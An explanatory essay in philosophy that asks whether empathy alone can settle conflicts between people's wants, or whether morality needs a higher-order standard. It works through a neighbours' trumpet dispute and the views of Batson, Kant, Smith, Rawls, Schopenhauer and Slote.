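# Can morality rest on empathy alone, or does it need a higher-order process to settle conflicting desires?

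## What is empathy, and what would it mean for morality to rest on it?

Empathy means sharing another person's feeling or imagining that person's situation from the inside. Many people hold that morality comes down to empathy, which decent people have and cruel people lack. Philosophers have argued over versions of this idea since the eighteenth century, and psychologists have run experiments on parts of it since the 1970s. But when two people want incompatible things, someone who feels for both still has to decide between them. Philosophers disagree about whether feeling can settle that decision or whether morality also needs a higher-order process, meaning a standard or procedure for determining which of people's wants and feelings should prevail.

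According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Empathy*, the psychologist Edward Titchener introduced the word "empathy" into English in 1909 as a translation of the German *Einfühlung*, or "feeling into". David Hume and Adam Smith, whose eighteenth-century theories still shape the debate, used "sympathy" to mean sharing what another person feels. Today "sympathy" usually means just feeling sorry for someone.

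### Three kinds of empathy

Suppose a woman tells her friend Tom that she has just lost her job. Batson (2009) uses a case like this in *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* to distinguish between states that people often call empathy.

Tom may feel his own stomach drop. This is emotional sharing, which means coming to feel something like what another person feels because that person feels it. A man in a panicking crowd can catch the panic without noticing where it came from, and psychologists call that contagion. Tom, by contrast, knows that his dread is about her job and not his. If the news mainly makes him anxious for himself, and he doesn't feel bad for her, psychologists call his reaction personal distress.

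Tom may also imagine how things look and feel from her position, with the rent due and her parents to tell. This is perspective-taking, and it has two versions. Tom can imagine how he would feel in her place, or how she feels, given her savings, temperament and history with that employer. The answers may differ, since Tom might have been glad to leave. Batson warns that people who put themselves in another's place can get so absorbed in their own reactions that they lose sight of the other person. Perspective-taking also doesn't require goodwill, since chess players and negotiators use it to beat their opponents.

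Or Tom may feel tender and worried on her behalf and want things to go well for her. This is empathic concern, which many writers call compassion. It means feeling for someone and wanting their good, without necessarily feeling as they do. Batson argues that it does not depend on emotional sharing, because people feel it for an unconscious accident victim, who has no feelings to share at that moment. Emotional sharing and concern can even involve opposite feelings. *Against Empathy* (Prinz, 2011) gives the example of a drug addict who takes another hit and feels euphoric. Someone who shared the addict's feeling would feel joy, while someone concerned for the addict would worry.

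Concern does not depend on likeness either. Batson and three colleagues asked undergraduate women to read an article about a volunteer helping "Kayla" recover from a badly broken leg. Depending on the version, Kayla was a 20-year-old student, a three-year-old child, an adult dog or a puppy. The readers rated the student as most similar to themselves, yet reported the least concern for her: 4.25 on a seven-point scale, against 5.42 for the child, 5.22 for the dog and 4.84 for the puppy. Batson thinks this suggests that concern for strangers grew out of parental care. The concern was also not even-handed, since the same injury drew more or less of it depending on who was hurt.

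These states tend to occur together, and researchers distinguish them differently. Persson and Savulescu (2017), in *The Moral Importance of Reflective Empathy*, hold that empathizing is imagining a feeling, never actually having it. Someone who empathizes with a man who has hit his thumb with a hammer imagines pain in their own thumb but does not feel it. Prinz and the psychologist Paul Bloom, the two critics whom Persson and Savulescu set out to answer, use "empathy" for emotional sharing only, and both view concern more favorably. Part of the dispute between defenders and critics of empathy is therefore narrower than it seems, because a person can distrust emotional sharing and still think compassion indispensable.

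### Four things empathy might supply

The phrase "rests on" is as ambiguous as the word "empathy". Empathy might be the origin of morality in human development, the motive to act, the means of making moral judgements, or the standard of what is right. Kauppinen (2016) distinguishes several such claims in *Empathy and Moral Judgment*. The distinction matters because evidence for one claim often does not support another.

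Kauppinen describes how a child might acquire a moral rule through empathy. The child meets several people whom others have cheated, shares their anger or hurt, and disapproves of the cheats. After enough cases, the child comes to disapprove of cheating as such. Years later, the same person condemns a cheat at once, without feeling anything for the victim. The rule would then have come from empathy, even though the person usually applies it without empathizing. One rival explanation is that children learn such rules from punishment and imitation. Researchers have tried to settle the question by studying people who lack some form of empathy, especially psychopaths, but Kauppinen considers the evidence from psychopathy inconclusive.

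The best-known evidence about why people help comes from Batson's laboratory. Participants watched another person receive electric shocks and had the chance to take that person's place. Some of them could easily leave instead. If people help only to end their own discomfort, these participants should have left, since that was the easier way to end it. But those in whom the experimenters had aroused strong empathic concern were still willing to help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that no such experiment can exclude every selfish explanation. The helpers may have foreseen, for example, that the memory of leaving would trouble them. Being moved to help someone also differs from being moved to do what is right, and Batson himself counts the wish to uphold justice or fairness as a different motive from altruism.

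As for judgement, Kauppinen recalls the photographs of a drowned Syrian boy on a Turkish beach in September 2015. Many people already knew that refugees were risking their lives to escape the war, but apparently they came to believe that Europe had a duty to help only when they saw the pictures. Empathy plainly had some influence on their judgement. The claim that empathy enters into every moral judgement is much stronger, and few philosophers now defend it. People condemn tax evasion, for instance, without picturing anyone it hurts.

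The standard of what is right is separate from how people come to recognise it. The photographs changed minds, but if Europe had a duty to the refugees in September, it presumably had one in August too, before the pictures appeared. If empathy supplies the standard, then facts about empathy make actions right or wrong. The philosopher Michael Slote comes close to this view, holding that an action is right or wrong depending on whether a person acting out of empathic concern for others could have done it.

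These claims all differ from sentimentalism, the view that moral judgements are founded on feelings rather than on reason alone. A sentimentalist can base these judgements on feelings other than empathy. Prinz, for example, builds morality on anger, guilt and admiration and leaves empathy out.

### Sufficiency and necessity

The sufficiency claim is that empathy alone is enough to reach a moral verdict. The necessity claim is that morality requires empathy, though it may require other things too. Enthusiasts often conflate the two. The psychologist Simon Baron-Cohen, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, makes an especially strong sufficiency claim when he calls empathy a "universal solvent" and writes that "any problem immersed in empathy becomes soluble".

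Empathy can be necessary for a moral judgment without being sufficient, or the reverse. A judge in a custody case may be unable to decide well without grasping how the child feels, but may also need a legal standard to decide by. Empathy is then necessary but not sufficient. A parent who hears a baby crying may know from feeling alone that someone should pick it up. A colder parent might reach the same conclusion from a rule about looking after one's children, so empathy is sufficient in this case but not necessary.

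An objection to one claim can therefore leave the other unaffected. The tax evader is a counterexample to necessity, at least for judgement, since people reach a verdict without empathizing. The example doesn't show whether empathy would be enough in a case with a visible victim. If someone felt for everyone involved and still had no verdict, that would count against sufficiency, but empathy could still be necessary for a good verdict. Eggers (2022), in *Are emotions necessary and sufficient for moral judgement*, lists the same two claims, applied to emotions in general, as separate premises in an argument that moral judgements consist of emotions.

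People can consistently take different positions on empathy's different roles. Persson and Savulescu think that empathy can play an essential part in moral motivation, but that reasoning has to discipline it harshly before it will motivate people to do the right things. Their view leans towards the claim that moral motivation needs empathy, while opposing the claim that empathy is enough for moral judgement.

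According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is fairly well established that natural empathy alone is not enough to keep people reliably moral. Much of the evidence concerns partiality, which means giving more weight to some people because they are nearby, loved or similar to oneself. People empathize more readily with members of their own group than with outsiders, and with one identifiable victim than with many. This evidence shows faults in how people distribute their empathy, but not what would happen if someone empathized fully and equally with everyone concerned.

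### Ann and Ben

That question is easier to see in an example without partiality. Ann and Ben are neighbours with a thin wall between them. Ann wants to play her trumpet this evening and Ben wants quiet, so they cannot both have what they want. They ask a third person, who has no stake in the matter and is equally fond of both, to say what should happen.

This third person empathises fully with both neighbours. They share some of Ann's eagerness to play and some of Ben's longing for silence, can imagine the evening from either side of the wall, and wish them both well. All three kinds of empathy are therefore present for both neighbours, so a lack of empathy cannot explain a bad decision. The stakes are deliberately small, and neither want is malicious. The example tests the sufficiency claim, not the necessity claim. Of the four roles, it concerns judgement and the standard of what is right.

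Ann and Ben have first-order desires, which are wants for some state of affairs, such as music or quiet. A second-order desire is a want whose content depends on other wants. The third person has one when they want Ann to get what she wants. If Ann lost interest in the trumpet this evening, the third person would no longer want her to play. Ann's music teacher wants her to practise whether she likes it or not, so that desire is only first-order, even though it is about Ann.

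In a lecture on Bishop Butler's argument that not all action comes from self-love, Moran (2025) distinguishes the subject of a desire, the person who has it, from its object, the thing it aims at. The wish for Ann to be satisfied belongs to the third person, although its object is Ann's satisfaction. The third person has the same wish for Ben, and the two wishes cannot both come true this evening.

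### Three senses of "higher-order"

Philosophers who say that something of a higher order must settle such conflicts do not all have the same thing in mind.

In one sense, a higher-order desire is a desire about desires. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt made this vocabulary standard in a 1971 paper about conflicts within a single person, though his definition is narrower than the one above. According to course notes from Pomona College, a second-order desire in Frankfurt's sense is a desire to have a certain first-order desire. His example is a doctor who treats addicts and wants to feel their craving in order to understand them, but does not want to act on it by taking the drug. Frankfurt therefore adds the second-order volition, the desire that a particular desire be the one that moves a person to act. An unwilling addict has this, because he wants to act on his desire to abstain rather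 than on his craving. Frankfurt uses the term "wanton" for a creature that has no such volitions and so, even when its desires conflict, has no preference about which one it acts on.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article *Moral Sentimentalism* (2014) traces the idea, which is older than the terminology, to the Earl of Shaftesbury. He wrote around 1700 that people can reflect on feelings such as pity and kindness and come to like or dislike the feelings themselves. In the neighbours example, the third person might notice a surge of pity for Ben and then approve of it or mistrust it.

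"Higher-order" can also mean a stance that corrects feelings. A distant tower looks small, but people allow for the distance when they judge its height. They can similarly allow for the fact that a friend's troubles feel larger than a stranger's. The result is still a feeling, but a steadier one. The classic versions of this stance are Hume's common point of view and Smith's impartial spectator, an imagined informed observer with no tie to either party.

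The remaining sense is a rule that ranks claims. Such a rule is called a decision rule when it is stated exactly, as in "choose the option with the largest total". A clerk who felt nothing for Ann or Ben could apply it if given the facts it requires. Braithwaite (1955) proposed a rule of this kind for two neighbours, a jazz trumpeter and a classical pianist, who disturbed each other by playing. Ann and Ben's case closely resembles theirs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Game Theory and Ethics*, Braithwaite was the first professional philosopher to formally apply game theory, the mathematics of interacting choices, to a problem in ethics.

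The sense of "higher-order process" matters to a sentimentalist. If a liking for certain feelings, or a corrected feeling, can decide between Ann and Ben, then morality may need more than empathy and still be founded entirely on feeling. If only a rule can decide, the sentimentalist has to explain why people should accept that rule rather than another, and whether that explanation ultimately rests on feeling.

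## Why might empathy be unable to settle a conflict between two people's wants?

The person Ann and Ben consult wishes both of them well but still has to choose between their conflicting wants. Immanuel Kant described a predicament of this kind when writing about the golden rule, Adam Smith when writing about anger, and the political philosopher John Rawls when writing about the principles of a just society. Together, their remarks form the main objection to the claim that empathy alone is sufficient for morality.

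### The convict and the judge

The golden rule is to treat others as you would want them to treat you. Following it requires imagining yourself in another person's position and acting on the result. Kant dismissed the rule as trivial in a footnote to *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals*, where he quoted a negative version: do not do to another what you do not want done to yourself. He argued that it provides no basis for duties to oneself. He also thought it could not establish a duty to help others, since many people would gladly go without help if that excused them from giving any. Finally, he objected that a criminal could use it to argue against the judge who punishes him.

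Kant mentions the criminal in only one clause, but the argument is easy to fill in. Hardly anyone, judges included, wants to be punished. If judges must not do to convicts what they would not want done to themselves, they must release nearly all of them. Imagining the convict's situation more fully doesn't help, because a judge who grasps what ten years in a cell would be like will only want more strongly to release him. Taylor, in *The Golden Rule*, reports a version of this criticism: if the rule is merely a principle of sympathy, it would oblige a judge to be extremely lenient.

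*Parfit and Kant on Impartiality* (2012), a post on a blog about Kant, points out that Kant quoted only the negative rule and that his criticisms may not apply to the positive rule of the Gospels. That is plausible for his complaint that the rule includes no duty to help others, since the negative version only forbids things. But the convict can use either version to argue against his punishment, saying "don't jail me, since you wouldn't want to be jailed" or "release me, since you would want to be released".

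The German philosopher Leibniz made a more general point in *New Essays*, about eighty years before Kant. People would like more than their share, but it does not follow that they ought to give others more than their share. Leibniz argued that the golden rule cannot serve as a standard even if it covers only what a just person would want, because people then need another standard to tell them which wants are just. *The Universal Rule of Equity*, a sermon by the hymn writer Isaac Watts, restricts the rule in this way by excluding wants that come from "sinful self-love". A starving man might be glad if his rich neighbour settled an estate on him for life, but Watts did not consider that a reasonable thing to want. His listeners therefore had to know what was reasonable before they could apply the rule. Leibniz still thought the rule could help people judge more fairly by making them look at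 a matter from other people's point of view.

Imagining the other side is enough to settle some wrongs. In his lecture *What We Could Rationally Will*, Parfit (2002) holds that the golden rule works best against acts that benefit the people who do them at a greater cost to others. Slave-owners would not will that slaves be treated as property if they supposed they were going to be slaves themselves. Imagining the other side gives a clear answer here because the slave-owner considered only his own side. The judge gains nothing from the sentence and has not made that mistake. His difficulty is that releasing the convict might fail other people, such as the victim or the next person the convict robs.

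According to the blog post, Parfit's answer to the convict is that the judge should imagine being in the position of everyone affected. The post objects that this overlooks the separateness of persons: each person has only their own life, so a benefit to one does not make up for a loss to another. Parfit admitted that his version of the rule might lead people to ignore uncompensated losses. A simpler problem is that a judge who has imagined every position is left with conflicting wishes, and must still decide how to weigh the convict's misery against everyone else's safety.

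### Smith's divided sympathy

Smith noticed that some feelings regularly pull an onlooker's sympathy in two directions. An onlooker can share a friend's grief without wishing anyone harm, but hatred and resentment are directed at someone. In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*, Smith writes that when a man is furious with someone who has wronged him, the onlooker's sympathy is "divided" between the two. Sympathy with the angry man makes the onlooker wish harm on his target, and sympathy with the target makes the onlooker fear that same harm. Fear for the target "damps our resentment for what the other has suffered".

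Smith made this point to explain why people approve of anger only when the angry person has toned it down, more than they would expect with almost any other passion. He was not objecting to sympathy, and he thought that divided sympathy could still favor one side. Audiences, for example, detest Iago as much as they esteem Othello, and delight in seeing Iago punished. They also resent an injury more when the victim bears it patiently, so their resentment cannot simply be a copy of the victim's.

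The audience presumably sides against Iago because he is the villain. If so, it has already judged him, and that judgement is directing its sympathy. A defender of sympathy can reply that the judgement itself came from feeling for Othello. That is a fair answer when one person has deliberately ruined another, but it does not help with Ann and Ben, because neither has wronged the other. Their adviser is in the position Smith describes, hoping for the music on Ann's behalf and dreading it on Ben's. Smith settled such conflicts by imagining an impartial spectator to correct sympathy.

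### Rawls on benevolence

Rawls gives the fullest statement of the objection in *A Theory of Justice* (1971; revised edition 1999). He discusses perfect altruists, whose desires depend entirely on what other people want. If a group of them has to decide what to do, and everyone votes to do whatever everyone else wants, nothing gets settled because nobody has proposed anything.

Ann and Ben could be unable to choose between music and quiet because they are too considerate. Suppose each imagines the evening from the other's side of the wall and now wants only whatever the other wants. This requires them to want the same outcome, but it doesn't determine whether that outcome is music or quiet. If Ben goes back to wanting quiet for its own sake, Ann will want quiet too, and they will have a quiet evening. Wanting what others want can settle the choice only if someone wants something independently.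 Rawls adds that a problem of justice arises only when at least two people have such independent wants.

In the original case, Ann and Ben each want something definite, so the adviser's empathy has material to work with. Rawls has a separate argument for situations like this one. He writes that loving someone includes wanting to advance that person's good as their own rational self-love would require. It is often clear enough how to do that for one person, but when the claims of several people conflict, "benevolence is at sea as long as its many loves are in opposition". He thinks it is pointless to tell someone in this position to do as benevolence dictates, because that advice assumes that self-interest has led them astray. But the adviser has no personal interest in the evening, just as Kant's judge had none in the sentence.

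Rawls calls love and benevolence "second-order notions" because they seek the good of particular people and take that good as already given. When those goods clash, he argues, benevolence provides no principle for deciding between them. He also calls benevolence a "higher-order" sentiment, so being higher-order in that sense is evidently not enough to settle conflicts. The adviser's second-order desire that Ann get what she wants does not rank her want against Ben's. Further wishes of the same sort would not help. If the adviser also wants the wishes for Ann and Ben both to come true, that adds another wish that cannot be satisfied this evening.

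Rawls then considers whether a more radical act of imagination, taken from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, would do better. A benevolent person imagines splitting into all the members of a society, each with separate experiences and memories, and cares about each of these future people as much as they now care about themselves. Rawls thinks this person would find his own principles of justice more attractive than maximising total happiness. But he also says that the situation alone does not settle what the person would choose. Suppose the adviser were about to become both Ann and Ben. The adviser would know exactly what each evening would be like and would care about both people, but one of them would still be disappointed.

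Rawls says that a benevolent person has no way to settle a conflict between other people's wants as long as they treat those people as separate persons. Someone who merged everyone's desires into one system, as he thinks classical utilitarians do when they judge by total happiness, could choose whatever produces the largest total. Rawls's own solution is for the benevolent person to follow the principles that people would agree to in a fair initial situation.

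### The argument in steps

The objection can be stated as follows for the neighbours, and it would run the same way for any two people with incompatible wants.

1. Ann and Ben want things that cannot both happen.
2. Someone who empathises fully with both has a feeling that favours Ann's playing and a feeling that favours Ben's quiet.
3. Nothing in these feelings determines which want should prevail.
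4. A moral verdict on the case has to determine which want should prevail, or on what terms to divide the evening.
5. So empathy with both neighbours, with nothing added, does not give a moral verdict on the case.
6. If the sufficiency claim were true, it would give one. So the sufficiency claim is false.

A practical person might challenge the first premise, since Ann could use a mute or practise at her sister's house, and someone who feels for both neighbours may be good at thinking of such solutions. Many quarrels do end this way, but they end because the wants turn out to be compatible. Compromise is different, and premise 4 allows for it. If Ann is to stop at an agreed hour, she will want ten and Ben will want seven, so the adviser faces the same problem about the hour instead of the trumpet.

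A single case in which empathy fails would refute the claim that morality can rest on empathy alone, because that claim covers all of morality. A defender could limit the claim to cases where nobody's wants conflict, as when a parent hears a baby crying. But that would exclude most of the cases in which people ask for moral advice.

Most of the dispute is about premise 3. Critics of empathy have at least three failures in mind, and each depends on a different assumption.

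### No verdict, two verdicts or the wrong verdict

Rawls holds that empathy cannot settle a conflict between two people's wants. This assumes that empathy includes no way to weigh one person's want against another's. The assumption seems right when an adviser feels about equally for two neighbours, Ann, who wants music, and Ben, who wants quiet. The adviser can report only that each will be disappointed if the other gets their way.

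Premise 3 looks less secure if Ann is desperate to play and Ben would only slightly prefer quiet. An adviser who shares both feelings will presumably feel more on Ann's account, and it would be odd to say that this adviser has no guidance at all. Rawls can reply that the difference in strength is only a fact about the two feelings, and that letting the stronger one win requires a further principle, which needs its own defence. But if comparing strengths is part of empathising with two people, premise 3 holds only when their feelings are equally strong.

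A second charge is that empathy leads to contradictory verdicts. If we empathise with Ann, we conclude that she should play, but if we empathise with Ben, we conclude that she should stop. This charge requires the stronger assumption that empathising with one person is enough to produce a verdict in that person's favour. Paul Bloom's writing on politics suggests that this often happens. A review in the Claremont Review of Books quotes his view that political opponents typically disagree about whom to empathise with, not whether to empathise. Bloom likewise writes in his Wall Street Journal essay *The Perils of Empathy* (2016) that people's positions often reflect their choice of whom to empathise with. If so, something other than the resulting empathy has to explain or justify that choice.

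Contradictory verdicts would be a bigger problem than no verdict for the claim that empathy is sufficient, because if empathy both required and forbade the trumpet, some other consideration would have to overrule it rather than just fill a gap. But it is doubtful that a person who feels for both sides at once reaches contradictory verdicts. Smith's onlooker has a wish and a fear that weaken each other, and neither is yet a judgement. The adviser can likewise wish that Ann could play and wish that Ben could have quiet, without believing both that she should play and that she shouldn't. Contradiction is more likely between partisans, such as Ann's mother empathising only with Ann and Ben's mother only with Ben. They may well reach opposite verdicts, each with complete confidence.

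Other critics accept that empathy often leads people to clearly favor one side, but object that they favor whoever they can imagine most vividly. Premise 3 of the argument must then be replaced with the claim that people's feelings lead them to favor one side partly because of vividness, which has no bearing on who should prevail.

Smith gives a good deal of evidence for this from everyday life and the theatre. He observes that losing a leg is generally a more real calamity than losing a mistress, yet many fine tragedies are about a loss of the second kind, and a tragedy about a leg would be ridiculous. He explains that people can easily enter into another person's disappointment or fear but not into bodily pain. Even among pains, they feel more for someone with a wound than for someone with gout, because they can picture a cut more distinctly. Familiarity also weakens the feeling, so a person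 who has watched a dozen dissections and as many amputations sees later operations with indifference, though presumably the patients suffer no less. These are only a shrewd observer's impressions, but Batson's study of Kayla's broken leg suggests the same thing.

Bloom applies the same point to policy. When a prisoner on temporary release assaults someone, people feel for the victim. The programme might have lowered crime overall, but nobody can feel for the people who would otherwise have been attacked, because nobody knows who they are. Empathy would then count against the programme even if it spared more people than it harmed.

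We can test the objection from vividness by changing Ann and Ben's adviser and keeping everything else the same. Smith says that people find it hard to enter into passions that depend on a particular habit of imagination, such as someone else's love affair. For a similar reason, he advises reserve in talking about one's own studies or profession. An adviser who once played in a brass band will find Ann's eagerness easy to share, while a night nurse who has spent years trying to sleep through other people's noise will feel more for Ben. They may give opposite advice although nothing about Ann, Ben or the wall has changed, which is a good reason to distrust both advisers. But the original example stipulated an adviser who empathises fully and equally with both neighbours, so the objection applies to real advisers but not to that one.

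### Would perfect empathy be enough?

An obvious defence of empathy is that bad verdicts may come from empathising with too few people, and that the cure is to empathise with everyone. Two contributors to LessWrong, a web forum about rationality, debated this defence in the comments on *Not By Empathy Alone*, a 2011 post that consists largely of extracts from a paper by Prinz. In one experiment Prinz cites, people whom the researchers had encouraged to empathise with a patient called Sheri moved her up a waiting list, ahead of needier patients. A commenter called byrnema objected that this empathy was lopsided, and that people wouldn't have moved Sheri up if they had also empathised with everyone else in the line. gwern, who wrote the post, answered that this view treats empathy like violence or drugs, as something to use more of whenever it fails to solve a problem.

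The defender of empathy then asked whether a perfectly empathetic person, if one could exist, would always choose as well as someone following any other moral system. The critic said no, and suspected that anyone who keeps broadening empathy to correct its mistakes is reinventing utilitarianism or some other standard theory. The critic also asked what empathetic grounds anyone could have for calling the Sheri decision a mistake, and suggested that people who call it one are really comparing it with what utilitarianism recommends.

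The defender partly agreed, and described the waiting list in terms of "utilons", or units of benefit. Sheri gains some by jumping the queue, the others lose some, and the aim is to maximise the total. But different people value different things, and the defender argued that empathy is how anyone finds out what to count as a benefit to each person. The critic was not persuaded, because utilitarians can look at what people choose, what they will pay for and what they say they want. Someone who used empathy to work out a masochist's preferences would probably get them wrong.

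The defender came to use "empathy" for any accurate way of estimating what others value. Another participant remarked that this would include reading studies of a community's preferences and assuming that a given member shares them, which most English speakers would not call empathy. The defender then raised a good test case, a sociopath who models other people's preferences very well but gives them no weight. Most people would say that the sociopath lacks empathy. If so, knowing what others want is not the same as empathy, and it does not guarantee a decent decision either.

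As the reply says, wider empathy does correct for vividness and one-sided verdicts, because someone who felt as much for each of the other patients as for Sheri would lose the special pull towards her. But calling the empathy "lopsided" implies that it ought to be even, and a person can't learn that from their feeling for Sheri. They have to think that the other patients count too. The defender could define perfect empathy as equal empathy for everyone affected. Even then, the defender reached a verdict about the waiting list only by adding up gains and losses. A doctor who empathised just as widely might treat the neediest patient first, even if another patient would benefit more.

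With this version of the reply, the defender gives up the claim that empathy is sufficient. Empathy still provides information about what people value, but the decision depends on a rule for combining that information. Extending empathy to more people doesn't help with Ann and Ben, because the adviser already feels for everyone involved. A defender who wants empathy alone to decide between them has to show that the adviser's existing feelings already determine the decision.

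## How do those who rest morality on compassion decide between people?

Arthur Schopenhauer, in 1840, and Michael Slote, in books published in 2007 and 2010, tried to derive all of morality from feeling for others. Both thought this feeling gives a good-hearted person more guidance than two opposed wishes alone. Schopenhauer derived a rule against doing harm from compassion and put it before the duty to help. Slote argued that people naturally feel more for some than for others, and that their obligations vary accordingly. If either is right, Ann and Ben's adviser may need only a good heart.

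### Schopenhauer's three motives

Schopenhauer wrote *On the Basis of Morality* in answer to a prize question from the Royal Danish Society. He argued by elimination that compassion is the motive behind every action of moral worth. He held that every action has a motive, and that every motive concerns somebody's good or suffering. People who act for their own good act from egoism, in which he included the hope of heaven, care for one's reputation and even the wish to perfect oneself. People who act to make others suffer act from malice. Neither kind of action has moral worth in his view, so an action with moral worth must aim directly at another person's good, and he called the motive for such actions compassion.

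His word for compassion, the German *Mitleid*, means "suffering with", and he used it for both emotional sharing and empathic concern. He thought that compassionate people feel another person's pain as that person's, and never suppose that they are in pain themselves. He also held that compassion responds directly only to suffering, and that a contented stranger leaves us indifferent or envious.

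To show that compassion is what people value, Schopenhauer invented two young men, Caius and Titus. Each loves a woman who prefers someone else, plans to murder his rival, and is certain nobody will find out. Both give up the plan. Caius does so for any reason a priest or philosopher might supply, such as fear of God's judgement or the thought that his principle could not serve as a universal law. Titus says that as he began to prepare, he saw what would happen to the other man, and pity overcame him. Schopenhauer asked his readers which man they would rather trust with their own fate.

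Most readers will probably choose Titus. But Titus is choosing between another man's life and his own desires, which is the situation in which, as Rawls observed, it makes sense to recommend benevolence. Arnold von Winkelried, another of Schopenhauer's examples, was a Swiss soldier who gathered the enemy's spears into his own body to save his comrades. He too had to weigh only his own interests against those of the people he felt for. Ann and Ben's adviser, by contrast, wants nothing from the evening and feels for both sides.

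Schopenhauer tried to say what compassion requires. He derived the virtue of justice from its weaker degree, which stops a person from hurting someone, and loving-kindness from its stronger degree, which moves a person to help. He combined the two in a Latin maxim that means "Harm no one; rather, help everyone as far as you can", and claimed that all the other virtues follow from these two.

Schopenhauer didn't think that people need to feel pity every time they refrain from stealing, because the feeling would often come too late. Decent people learn once and for all how much pain injustice causes, adopt the rule "harm no one", and keep to it by self-control. He compared such principles to a reservoir, which people fill from the spring of compassion because the spring does not always flow. If their commitment to the rule weakens, fresh compassion can restore it. For example, someone tempted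 to keep a purse they have found will most readily return it if they picture the loser's distress. Schopenhauer thought this was why advertisements for lost money so often mentioned that the loser was a poor man or a servant.

Stored compassion would explain why people condemn tax evasion without picturing a victim. Schopenhauer discussed a similar case, cheating the state treasury, and agreed that nobody can pity a treasury. He said people condemn the cheat for breaking a rule that all honourable people keep, and that the rule came from compassion for other victims. The adviser can also draw on stored compassion, but only if people felt more compassion for one side in similar quarrels in the past. If they felt for both the musician and the sleeper in those quarrels, they had no more reason than the adviser has to adopt a rule favouring either.

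### Does "harm no one" come from compassion?

A rule against harming one person to benefit another settles many conflicts. Suppose an orderly on a cold hospital ward could take the blanket off one sleeping patient and spread it over two who are shivering. If not harming comes first, the orderly must leave the blanket where it is. But the orderly also feels compassion for the two shivering patients, who together suffer more than the sleeping patient would. It isn't obvious why compassion should make the orderly care more about making one patient cold than about leaving two cold.

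Schopenhauer seems to answer that refraining from harm takes less compassion than helping. That could explain why many people who would never rob a stranger also never give a stranger anything. It doesn't show that refraining from harm should take priority when the two conflict, because a person with plenty of compassion is moved to do both.

At other points Schopenhauer relied on something besides compassion. He justified fighting off an attacker with the axiom that the cause of a cause is also the cause of its effect, which he said the understanding supplies in advance of experience. The attacker is therefore the cause of whatever his victim has to do in self-defence, and the victim does him no wrong. A compassionate victim might feel for the injured attacker, but a principle about who is responsible for the blow justifies it.

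He also proposed a measure of injustice, which amounts to a fraction:

injustice of an act = harm to the other person ÷ gain to oneself

A starving man who steals a loaf does the baker a little harm and saves his own life, so the fraction is small. A rich landowner who cheats a poor man of his last penny does great harm for a trivial gain, so the fraction is very large. This fits the common view of the two thefts. But the formula compares an agent's own gain with a victim's loss, and the adviser has no gain to compare.

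The formula is also hard to reconcile with his remark that tricking a man out of a hundred thalers is equally unjust whether he is rich or poor, though it weighs more on the conscience if he is poor. Perhaps he meant only that both frauds are the same kind of wrong. Even so, what makes them the same kind of wrong is that the money belonged to someone else, and people don't learn who owns money by feeling compassion for everyone who wants it.

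Schopenhauer despised philosophers who excluded animals from morality, yet he defended eating meat. He argued that the capacity for pain increases with intelligence, so people in cold northern countries would suffer more from going without meat than animals suffer in a quick death, which he wanted slaughterers to ease with chloroform. He decided between people and animals by comparing their suffering and choosing the smaller amount. This decision rule overrides "harm no one" here, because slaughtering an animal harms it.

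The maxim "Harm no one" can't settle the dispute between Ann and Ben unless they already know which of them has a claim to the evening. If Ann's trumpet harms Ben, she must stop. But Schopenhauer also counted an injury to someone's freedom as a wrong, and forbidding Ann to play in her own home restricts hers. His view that compassion responds only to suffering doesn't favour Ben either. Ben would suffer from the noise, but Schopenhauer treated every unsatisfied wish as a kind of suffering, so Ann's longing to play would count as suffering too.

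### Slote's theory of warmth

Unlike Schopenhauer's theory, Slote's offers an explanation of why feeling itself should make some claims stronger than others. He set it out in *The Ethics of Care and Empathy* (2007) and *Moral Sentimentalism* (2010), and summarised the second book in Roughley and Schramme's collection *On Moral Sentimentalism* (2015). By empathy he means emotional sharing, and he agrees with many psychologists that concern for others develops out of it.

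Slote begins by explaining moral approval. Suppose a woman sees a man sit up all night with a sick friend, and his warm concern for the friend warms her too. According to Slote, her warmth is moral approval, an empathic response to someone else's empathy. If the man had walked out on his friend, his coldness would have chilled her, and that chill would have been disapproval.

Slote then explains moral words with an idea from the philosopher Saul Kripke. People use "red" for whatever in objects typically gives them the experience of red. Slote thinks they use "morally good" in much the same way, for whatever in agents produces this empathic warmth, namely the agents' own caring. From this he derives the test that an action is wrong if and only if it expresses a lack of fully developed empathic concern for others.

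Differences in empathy determine whose claims come first. People feel more for a child they can see drowning than for a distant child whom a donation to Oxfam would save, and they think it worse to ignore the drowning child. They feel more for people in danger now than for people who will be in danger later, and more for family than for strangers. They flinch more from causing harm than from letting it happen. Slote finds the match between these feelings and ordinary moral judgements too general to be an accident. He concludes that empathy is part of what people mean by "right" and "wrong", and that its partiality is mostly correct.

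If people are in fact more reluctant to cause harm than to allow it, the orderly has a reason to leave the blanket alone. Slote explains the difference using the psychologist Martin Hoffman's work on discipline. When a child hurts another child, a parent points out the pain, and the child who caused it feels bad. After this happens several times, the child resists hurting people, even without having learned a moral rule. This is plausible as psychology, but parents choose what to point out. They could try to make a child feel just as bad each time it fails to comfort a classmate. Parents who make more of a shove presumably already think the shove is worse.

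### Two warm-hearted advocates

Slote's differences in feeling give Ann and Ben's adviser little help. Both neighbours are near and present, the adviser is equally fond of them, and the advice would be the cause whichever of them is disappointed. Neither decision need express a lack of concern, so by Slote's test neither is wrong. Slote could accept that, since perhaps morality requires only that people settle small quarrels between friends kindly, whichever way they decide. But the test would give the same result if each neighbour's livelihood were at stake, and then it is harder to accept that either answer will do.

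Ann would disturb Ben by her own act, so if she has full empathy she will flinch from it. Ben, if he is equally considerate, will flinch from silencing her. Slote says people don't feel empathy for themselves as they do for others, and he allows for ordinary self-concern alongside empathy. But he doesn't think it morally wrong to neglect one's own interests, so his theory would let each neighbour give way without determining which of them should.

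Suppose two more people join in. Ann's brother knows what the trumpet means to her and pleads for the music. Ben's daughter knows how badly he has been sleeping and pleads for quiet. Both speak from warmth, and an onlooker will be warmed by both. If approval consists of being warmed in this way, the onlooker approves of both.

Slote could reply that the brother is cold towards Ben and that the onlooker should feel chilled by this. But Slote expects even full empathy to be stronger for one's family, so a brother who favours his sister need not be at fault, provided that he feels something for Ben too. The onlooker can consistently approve of both advocates, since two people can behave well on opposite sides of a quarrel, as lawyers do. However, the onlooker then has only an opinion of the brother and the daughter, which does not answer the neighbours' question about what should happen this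 evening.

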